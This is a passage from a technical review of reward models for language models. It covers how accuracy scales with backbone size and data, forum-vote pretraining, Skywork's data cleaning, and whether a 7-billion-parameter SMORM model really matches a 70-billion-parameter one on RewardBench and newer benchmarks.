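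Training is also harder than with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Drago and colleagues prove that no model whose four responses behave as they want can have a convex loss, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more data. For two attributes, they give a procedure that finds the best solution.

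Annotators could choose "incomparable" when a prompt is unclear as well as when attributes conflict. In the first case, training would wrongly treat the label as evidence of a conflict. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements examined in *Diverging Preferences*.

Combining the four responses with a few attribute ratings might work better than using either alone. With three attributes, the remaining unknowns are one angle of rotation, a possible mirror image and the scale of the conflict. In principle, a few ratings could determine all three and show which score belongs to which attribute. Nobody appears to have tried this with language models, and Drago and colleagues' example is a simple grid world with two or three objectives.

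## How accuracy depends on model size and amount of data

A larger backbone or more data can make a reward model more accurate without a change to the loss function. Judging whether a better loss can replace a tenfold increase in model size requires knowing how large these effects are. Nearly all the experiments that measure these effects use single-score reward models or judges that pick the better of two answers.

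### An early formula

Bai and colleagues trained seven single-score reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Every model went through the comparisons only once, so its accuracy partway through training also showed what a smaller dataset would achieve. For the helpfulness comparisons, they summarised the results in one formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

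P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, using ten times as many parameters adds 1.6 percentage points to accuracy, and using ten times as much data adds 3.5.

Under this formula, making a model ten times smaller lowers its accuracy by 0.007 · log 10. Making up for this takes k times as much data, where 0.015 · log k = 0.007 · log 10. This gives k = 10^(7/15), or about 2.9, whatever the base of the logarithm. A 7-billion-parameter model with three times the data would therefore be about as accurate as a 70-billion-parameter one.

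The effects look small partly because the labels were noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons, and a reward model cannot predict labels that are close to arbitrary.

The formula also doesn't hold for every dataset. When Bai and colleagues trained models on comparisons of summaries instead, accuracy followed no simple trend and changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries.

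### Fifteen million forum votes

Before training each model on human comparisons, Bai and colleagues trained it on preference pairs made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba studied this kind of training on a much larger scale in *WorldPM*. Forum users vote on answers, so two answers to the same question with different vote totals form a preference pair that nobody has to pay for.

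The choice of forum strongly affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B reward models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum scored 84.4 on RewardBench with StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so much of what the model learned carried over to other subjects.

The team then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss and each pair only once. It tracked the models' loss on twelve test sets as the amount of training data grew.

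| What the test measures | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deceptive flaws, such as planted errors or polished but irrelevant answers | improves | improves | improves |
| Objective knowledge, such as mathematics, code and science | no improvement on any of six tests | slight improvement on two tests, decline on some harder ones | improves on all six tests |
| Subjective preference, as judged by Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2 annotators and GPT-4 | no lasting improvement | no lasting improvement | no lasting improvement |

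A plausible explanation for the result on objective knowledge is that a model can learn about correctness from votes for correct solutions only if it can identify what makes them correct. A small model may be unable to do this, and so may learn only what popular answers look like.

Very early in training, the reward model correctly ranked 82 percent of forum pairs in which the better answer was longer, but only 57 percent of pairs in which it was shorter. Further training slowly improved accuracy on the second group and left accuracy on the first roughly unchanged. Much of the extra data therefore taught the model that a shorter answer can be better.

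This can lower scores on subjective tests if the judges like long, heavily formatted answers. After the team corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, but more data still didn't help. The correction hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, so style can't explain the lack of progress there. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test annotators also have different preferences about things other than style.

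### Fine-tuning with 7,000 to 800,000 pairs

Forum training can also serve as a first stage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets of different sizes, with and without forum training beforehand. They report the gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the gains in points. The largest gain, 14 percent on a test of code, is a rise from 60.8 to 69.3. The table shows average accuracy over their eight tests of objective knowledge.

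| Fine-tuning data | 7B | 7B with forum training | 72B | 72B with forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 67.3 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 68.1 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow collection, 800,000 pairs | 72.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

Forum training helped most when there were few pairs for fine-tuning. With 7,000 pairs, it added 5.2 points to the larger model's accuracy and 2.6 to the smaller one's. With 800,000 pairs, the larger model gained less than a point.

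The columns without forum training also give a second estimate of how far more data can make up for a smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs did as well as the 72-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000, so eight times the data made up for ten times the size. The 2022 formula gives a factor of about three. Both numbers are rough, and the datasets here differ in quality as well as size.

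In Bai and colleagues' formula, a larger model's accuracy lead over a smaller one does not depend on the amount of data. Here the lead grew from 2.4 points with 7,000 pairs to 5.7 with 800,000, which suggests that larger models gain more from additional data. On Chatbot Arena votes, the lead was only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

### How Skywork cleaned 40 million pairs

WorldPM used forum votes as they were. In contrast, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to find and remove bad labels in two stages.

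In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each of about 1 million pairs, describing the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user wanted and how to judge the answers. Annotators then used these notes to label some of the pairs. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models on other points, but had to make the final decision themselves.

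The team repeated the following procedure eight times. It trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on pairs labelled by people. It then searched the remaining data for pairs similar to the test pairs, taking more for those that were harder for the reward model. It took eight for each pair the model got wrong and 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, for each pair it got right with probability p (four for a probability of 0.6, one for 0.9). Several language models voted on the labels of the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. A modest amount of human work could therefore influence many labels.

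The second stage needed no human labelling. The team trained another reward model only on pairs that people had checked. The team then kept a remaining pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. Overall, the team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

### Which part of the cleaning helped

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method in the first of the eight rounds. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Language-model filtering raised the score by 0.9 points more when the prompts included human-labelled examples.

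A separate test compared three ways of organising the human work.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs judged from the conversation and answers alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with the language model's notes | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes, search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began. The gain from unaided judgement is too small to separate from these differences, but the gain from the full procedure is clear. People seem to have helped more by checking answers than by adding their own first impressions.

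More data helped only after it was cleaned. In an early version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding cleaned pairs kept raising the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs outscored the best open 70-billion-parameter reward model on the average of six benchmarks.

Adding discarded pairs with reversed labels improved the results again. A preference label has only two possible values, so reversing a wrong one makes it right, but the team didn't check how many of the reversed labels were correct.

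### Small models that beat larger ones

The team trained eight single-score reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The table compares them with four earlier ones, including the 70-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
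| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with reversed pairs | 97.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
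| First Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| First Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| NVIDIA, Llama 3.1 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

INF-ORM had the highest average score among the earlier open models. The new 1.7-billion-parameter model has a higher average with about a fortieth of the parameters. It beats INF-ORM on five of the seven tests and scores lower on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model beats all the earlier open models on all seven tests.

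In the clearest case of small reward models overtaking much larger ones, the improvement came from data. The best evidence is the pair of Llama 3.1 8B models in the table, which have the same backbone and loss. Increasing the training data from about 80,000 preference pairs to 26 million raised the average score from 69.1 to 85.8. The gain on RewardBench was only 3.3 points, but the score on RM-Bench's hard cases rose from 49.3 to 86.5.

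Changes to the loss had helped much less. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models derived from the first 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, some with modified losses and others with modified architectures. None had a higher average score than the original, although one came within 0.2 points.

Larger models still scored higher when trained on the same data. Among the Qwen3 models, the average score rose by 4.3 points from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, by 2.6 from 1.7 to 4 billion, and by 1.5 from 4 to 8 billion. The gains were larger on tasks that require factual knowledge. On RewardBench 2, the factuality score rose from 58.2 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 79.8 for the largest, while the mathematics score rose from 71.6 to 77.0.

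With the same training data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 backbone of the same size. That gap is larger than the gain from increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing two model sizes can therefore be misleading if the backbones come from different families.

The older 70-billion-parameter models also had much less data. The Skywork team didn't train a model of that size on its 26 million pairs, because of the cost. Such a model would probably have scored higher. Some of the gains may also come from overlap between public training data and the benchmarks. The first Skywork dataset had such overlap, and RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from well-known public test sets.

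An experiment on code had similar results on a smaller scale. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained single-score reward models on pairs of programs, one of which passed every test while the other failed at least one. The programs came from a set of 24,000 verified problems. The best-of-8 column shows how often the chosen program was correct, averaged over four coding benchmarks.

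| Reward model | RM-Bench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 82.9 | 39.8 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 84.1 | 44.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 81.5 | 41.2 |

CodeScaler's 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on RM-Bench than a Skywork model twice its size. But Liu and colleagues had measured a score of 82.6 for the same Skywork model, which would make the two nearly equal. The Skywork model was also better at choosing programs.

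### Where more data stops helping

The failure of uncleaned pairs in the Skywork project matches earlier results by Shen and colleagues (2024), who often found no benefit from adding more comparisons from the same source. A reward model has little to learn from new pairs that repeat what a dataset already covers or repeat its mistakes.

Judges that work from written criteria seem to stop benefiting from more data especially early. *CDRRM* (2026) trains one language model to write criteria for each prompt and another to compare answers using them. The average score was 85.6 when the first model had 1,000 training examples and 86.0 when it had 12,000. The judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, then stayed about level up to 20,000. The paper attributes this to explicit criteria, which make the task simpler. Another possible reason is that the second model could already compare answers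 fairly well and needed only a few examples to learn the required format and standards.

A few thousand prompts can also greatly improve the accuracy of a judge that reasons before it answers. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two stories a 32-billion-parameter judge would prefer. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded each correct verdict. Accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 percent over 300 steps of 16 prompts (4,800 in total) and was still rising at the end.

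The training method mattered as much as the data. In a separate comparison, the small model agreed with the larger judge in 83.2 percent of cases when trained with reinforcement learning, but in 64.7 percent when trained to imitate the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger judge matched the votes of Reddit users in 79 percent of cases. The most accurate version was not always the best one for training a policy.

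Adding comparisons brings diminishing returns in policy optimisation as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that the highest gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Reward models with 400 million parameters

In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) tested how small a reward model can be if it has only one kind of task. She used ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions instead of only from left to right. Its input was an instruction and two answers, followed by "The better option is choice" and a blank. She trained the model to fill in the blank with 0 or 1.

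Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one combined model on all the data. The larger model in the last row is a multi-objective reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2.

| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
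| One combined model, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| NVIDIA, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The reasoning specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size. But the combined model scored 10.8 points below the three specialists, and even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat it. Averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. Models of this size seem to have too little capacity to handle all three tasks well, although the differences could also come from the training settings.

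To use the specialists, a developer has to know what kind of task each prompt is. RewardBench's categories identify the task, but real prompts would need another model to sort them. Pan's models also read both answers together, whereas the official test scores them separately, so the comparison with the NVIDIA model isn't exact. She acknowledges this and argues that many applications could also show the model both answers.

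Chat was the weakest category. Training the model on ordinary conversations beforehand raised its chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, which suggests that the small model had too little conversational training data as well as too little capacity.

### Reward models that reason

Size appears to matter more when a reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of such models rose steadily with size, up to 32 billion parameters. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the scores of the two versions of J1, another reasoning judge, show how much difference size can make.

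| Test | J1, 8B | J1, 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 60.3 | 66.3 | 6.0 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 93.3 | 7.6 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 82.7 | 9.3 |
| Questions with checkable answers | 59.2 | 72.9 | 13.7 |

As with WorldPM, the larger model gained most on questions with a correct answer and least on human preferences. This is expected, because a judge that works through a problem must be able to solve it, or at least spot a mistake in someone else's solution.

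A small model trained on better data can still outscore much larger reasoning models. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 74.5, while the two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models scored 69.8 and 73.0. But on RM-Bench, where many questions involve mathematics or code, the better RM-R1 model scored 83.9 and the small Skywork model scored 74.4.

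Giving a judge more time to reason can also improve its accuracy without increasing its size. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8 at its low reasoning setting, 81.9 at medium and 86.2 at high. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.0 without writing any reasoning. It scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) but lower on reasoning and code.

### Evidence from several attributes

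All the reward models in these experiments return a single score or verdict, except the NVIDIA model in Pan's comparison. CDRRM considers several criteria but combines them into one judgement. There is less evidence on multi-objective reward models, and it comes from studies that mainly tested something else.

The best evidence on model size comes from Ahrabian and colleagues, who trained a set of backbones on HelpSteer2's five attributes. With the same ratings, Qwen2.5 scored 27.5 points higher on RewardBench at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. NVIDIA's five-attribute model with 70 billion parameters scored only another 5.9 points higher. Its backbone and training settings differ, so this second gap is a rough guide to the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

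The diffusion reward model lost little accuracy when its developers halved the number of rated answers, but its frozen backbone limits how much it can learn from more ratings. SMORM trains the whole backbone, but its gains came from adding preference data, and its developers didn't vary the number of ratings.

Larger models may also have less conflict between qualities. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, errors on helpfulness rose by 7.4 percent in their 13-million-parameter single-score model but by only 1.5 percent in the 52-billion-parameter one. If the same holds for attribute ratings, small backbones would benefit most from carefully balancing the attributes. Nobody appears to have varied both backbone size and the number of attribute ratings in the same experiment, so it isn't known how many more ratings a 7-billion-parameter model would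 need to match one ten times larger.

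## Does a 7-billion-parameter model really match a 70-billion one?

SMORM is the main published evidence that a better training loss can make up for a backbone ten times smaller. Zhang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model reached 89.0 on RewardBench using its attribute scores. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, reached 88.8. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Zhang and colleagues still describe the smaller model as outperforming the larger one.

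### A lead of four questions

The 7-billion-parameter model leads by 0.25 points before rounding. Each of the 358 Chat comparisons counts for 0.07 points of the overall score, so the model would have lost its lead if it had got four more of them wrong.

A different set of similar questions would also have given slightly different scores. For a category with n comparisons and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table's standard errors use this formula and the category sizes in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). The calculation for Reasoning is based on the assumption that accuracy is equal on mathematics and code.

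| Category | Comparisons | SMORM 7B | NVIDIA 70B | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Safety | 740 | 91.6 | 92.8 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 89.0 | 90.7 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Overall | 2,985 | 89.0 | 88.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The standard error of the overall score is 0.64 points for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger one. If their errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to 2.1 points. The uncertainty is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions, but even if the standard error of the difference were half as large, it would still be almost twice the lead. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

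Published scores for the same model can differ by more than 0.25 points. Wang and colleagues listed ArmoRM at 90.8 in June 2024, while Zhang and colleagues list it at 90.4, with a lower Safety score.

The two models are therefore level overall on RewardBench. The smaller one did better on Chat, the easiest category, and somewhat worse on Safety and Reasoning.

### What changed besides the loss

The 7-billion-parameter model also learned from 40,000 preference pairs that NVIDIA's model did not have. Zhang and colleagues then used these pairs to train a gating network. The next table shows what each step added.

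| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ratings only, mean of attributes | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 |
| SMORM 7B, mean of attributes | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| SMORM 7B, gating network | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| NVIDIA 70B, ratings only, tuned weights | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

Without the gating network, the smaller model scores 9 points lower than the larger one. The network adds 18.7 points on Chat Hard alone, which is surprising because a single-score Mistral model trained on the same pairs scored only 51.7 in that category. The gain probably comes from reducing the weight of complexity and verbosity, which both raise a response's score under the plain mean.

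Using a gating network is reasonable, since NVIDIA's model also had tuned weights. But Zhang and colleagues report no gating network for the model trained on ratings alone. Better weights might have raised that model's score a great deal too, so we can't tell from the table how much of the final 89.0 depends on joint training.

The backbones differ in training as well as size. Zhang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, while NVIDIA started from the Llama 3 70B base model, which had no such training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from different versions of the same language model and found that abilities gained in this later training seemed to carry over. This may have given the smaller model an advantage, although Llama 3 was newer.

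Even so, 89.0 is a high score for this backbone. Eurus, another reward model built on Mistral 7B, scored 82.8 on the same four categories. SMORM's combination of data, loss and gating network works well, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### A stronger 70-billion-parameter baseline

Four months after NVIDIA's 88.8, Wang and colleagues reached 92.4 with a model of the same size. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on HelpSteer2's ratings of the same five attributes, using the ordinary regression loss. Their score was 3.4 points above that of SMORM's 7-billion-parameter model, or about four standard errors.

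Some of this improvement may come from how NVIDIA selected its models. It kept the version of the earlier model with the lowest loss on held-out ratings, but used RewardBench itself to choose the later model's version and attribute weights, which tends to inflate the score. The new backbone probably mattered more, since it also did better than Llama 3 70B in NVIDIA's early experiments.

| Reward model | Backbone | Ratings | Preference pairs | RewardBench |
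|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA 70B, June 2024 | Llama 3 base | 20,000 answers | none | 88.8 |
| SMORM 7B | Mistral Instruct | 20,000 answers | 40,000 | 89.0 |
| SMORM 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 20,000 answers | 80,000 | 90.4 |
| ArmoRM 8B | FsfairX, from Llama 3 | 585,000 answers | 1 million | 90.4 |
| NVIDIA 340B | Nemotron-4 base | 20,000 answers | none | 92.0 |
| NVIDIA 70B, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 20,000 answers | none | 92.4 |
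| First Skywork 8B | Llama 3.1 | none | 80,000 | 93.1 |

The July 2025 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper has an error in the row for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model. Its scores are one column too far to the right, so the overall score of 92.0 appears under Chat and the Reasoning score of 93.7 appears as the average. The model actually leads SMORM's 7-billion-parameter model by 3.0 points, not 4.7.

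The later 70-billion-parameter model scored about the same as the 340-billion-parameter one, and both were trained on the same ratings with the same type of loss. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its strength as a baseline unless the backbones are comparable. Malik and colleagues found a similar effect in mathematics, where reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama, all trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

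### The 8-billion-parameter model and its data

SMORM's 8-billion-parameter model is easier to compare with other models because it was trained on preference pairs that the Skywork team had collected for its own reward models. Liu and colleagues report that the first Skywork model of this size scored 93.1 after training on about 80,000 such pairs with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and no attribute ratings. SMORM's attribute scores reached 90.4 with HelpSteer2's ratings, a gating network and the same number of Skywork pairs.

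The 2.7-point difference is about three standard errors. It doesn't prove that joint training did harm, because the training settings may have differed and Zhang and colleagues give no result for this model's single-score head. But a developer who only wants a high overall score could get one from the preference pairs without paying for ratings.

Zhang and colleagues' own preference-only baseline, Llama 3.2 3B trained on the Skywork pairs, scored 65.8, which is 27 points below the Skywork team's model. Its Reasoning score was 49.6, no better than guessing. Joint training raised the single-score head to 69.6. The smaller backbone is unlikely to explain the 27-point gap. In the second Skywork series, which used one dataset for all sizes, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 3.4 points less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Poor training settings are a more likely cause, and a badly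 trained baseline is easier to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that their 8-billion-parameter model equals ArmoRM, which had "15.9× more data". The figure appears to come from adding rated answers and preference pairs together:

(585,400 + 1,004,400) / (20,000 + 80,000) = 15.9

Most of ArmoRM's total is data for its gating network. The ratio is 29 for rated answers alone and 12.6 for preference pairs. The sum counts human ratings from HelpSteer2 and machine-made ones from UltraFeedback equally, although they differ greatly in cost. It also leaves out the preferences used to train ArmoRM's backbone, FsfairX.

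ArmoRM's scores determined the labels of about 73 percent of the Skywork pairs, so SMORM's 8-billion-parameter model benefited indirectly from ArmoRM's larger training dataset. This result shows that a small dataset can pass on much of what ArmoRM learned, but not that 100,000 examples could have replaced ArmoRM's data from the start.

### Biases in RewardBench

Models can also gain points on RewardBench for reasons unrelated to general quality. In the Chat Hard category, GPT-4 rather than people labelled the correct response in 176 of the 456 comparisons. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA examined these comparisons after their best 70-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 on Chat Hard and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 91.4.

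| Source of the correct label | Comparisons | NVIDIA 70B | Skywork 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 280 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 | 176 | 80.7 | 93.8 |

The Skywork model got 26 more questions right, and GPT-4 had labelled 23 of them. The Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements, while NVIDIA's model had learned only from people. Wang and colleagues suggest that this gave it an advantage over NVIDIA's model. If the Skywork model's lead throughout Chat Hard had been only 1.1 points, as it was on the human-labelled questions, its overall score would have been about 1.1 points lower.

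This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 scored only 74.3 on Chat Hard, and ArmoRM, which learned mostly from machine-made ratings, scored 76.8. Both scored below NVIDIA's first 70-billion-parameter model, at 80.3, so exposure to GPT-4's judgements does not guarantee a high score. The GPT-4-labelled questions also differ from the others in their sources and kinds of wrong answers, and the Skywork data may have included more examples like them.

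The correct answers to the mathematics questions are reference solutions written by people, while a language model wrote the incorrect ones. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising human writing, without checking the mathematics. This may help explain why a 3-billion-parameter SMORM model scored 73.3 on Reasoning but only 50.7 on Chat.

Training data can also overlap with the test, although removing most of the overlap from Skywork's first dataset did not lower the score of its 8-billion-parameter model. More subtly, developers choose data and settings to raise their RewardBench scores. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and its successor correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark. They see this as a possible sign that developers have adapted their models to RewardBench.

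Liu and colleagues found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably bring better results on newer benchmarks. All the models in the SMORM comparison score within or just below this range. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard provides less independent evidence than 20 unrelated models would.

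### What newer benchmarks changed

Most newer tests address one or more of these problems.

| Benchmark | Task | Standard for the correct answer | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | find the one correct answer among four | mostly correctness or following instructions | mostly new prompts from real users |
| RM-Bench | choose between two answers | correctness | varies style separately from content |
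| PPE Preference | choose between two answers | people's votes | real users' prompts and choices |
| PPE Correctness | choose the best of many answers | checkable solutions | questions from established tests such as MATH |
| RMB | compare pairs and choose from larger sets | agreement with people or a language model | helpfulness and harmlessness in best-of-n selection |
| JudgeBench | choose between two answers | correctness | difficult questions in areas such as coding |

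Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two halves, one measuring how well a reward model predicts which answer people will vote for and the other how well it recognises correct answers. A model can do well on the first and still fail to recognise a correct proof.

RewardBench 2 changes the format the most. Random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50, and a reward model fails a question if it scores any of the three wrong answers above the correct one. If the model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong one 90 percent of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it succeeds on 0.9³ = 73 percent of questions. In practice the comparisons are related, because they all involve the same correct answer, but the example shows why scores are so much lower than on the original RewardBench.

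Malik and colleagues took about 70 percent of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users, and found no overlap between the prompts and twenty widely used tests of language models. Six categories count equally toward the score: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers.

The last category, called Ties, includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones, so that a policy trained on the scores doesn't learn an arbitrary preference for red over green.

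RewardBench 2 also has problems. Language models still decide which answers count as accurate in the factual category, where two of them must agree. The overall score is also less precise than on the original benchmark, because small categories such as Ties (102 questions) and precise instructions (160) have as much weight as large ones. The same calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 72.8 gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a 1-point lead means even less than on the original.

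### The same models on newer tests

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a table of model scores on five newer benchmarks, with PPE's two halves listed separately. The table below includes five of these models and adds their original RewardBench scores from other sources.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM 8B | FsfairX 8B | First Skywork 8B | NVIDIA 70B, ratings and preferences | Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B |
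|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 62.9 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 70.2 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 56.6 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| Average without RewardBench | 62.3 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 76.9 |

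The last three models are within 0.8 points of one another on RewardBench, but their averages on the newer tests range from 64.8 to 76.9. Models with similar RewardBench scores can therefore perform very differently on other tests. This could also be true of SMORM's 7-billion-parameter model and NVIDIA's first 70-billion-parameter one, which were compared only on RewardBench.

ArmoRM shows that a multi-objective reward model can lead on RewardBench and still fall behind on newer tests. It uses the same backbone as FsfairX. With 19 attribute scores and a gating network, it scores about 6 points higher than FsfairX on RewardBench, but it averages 2 points lower on the newer tests. It still leads on RewardBench 2, which tests several of the same skills as the original, but trails on RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE Preference.

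The size of this deficit is uncertain. Liu and colleagues measured higher scores for ArmoRM on RM-Bench and JudgeBench (59.7 instead of 53.2 on JudgeBench) and a slightly lower score on PPE Correctness. With their figures, ArmoRM's average rises to 63.5, still below FsfairX's. The extra attributes may help with inspecting answers, but there is no sign here that they improved accuracy in general.

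A small model can beat a larger one on the newer tests. Skywork's second 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model leads NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model by 9 points, but it is a single-score model and its lead comes mainly from its training data. Another 8-billion-parameter model from this series has the highest score, 84.1, in Malik and colleagues' table for RewardBench 2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5 as judges. These language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

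SMORM does not appear in either table. On RM-Bench, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.4 using its attribute scores without the gating network, compared with 72.2 for NVIDIA's later model. The gating network might close part of this gap, as it did on RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues' own reward models give a better idea of what a larger backbone adds. They trained Llama 3.1 Instruct at both sizes with the Bradley–Terry loss and released a strong model at each size.

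| RewardBench 2 category | 8B | 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 74.3 | 81.3 | 7.0 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | −2.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 69.9 | 8.2 |
| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | −1.2 |
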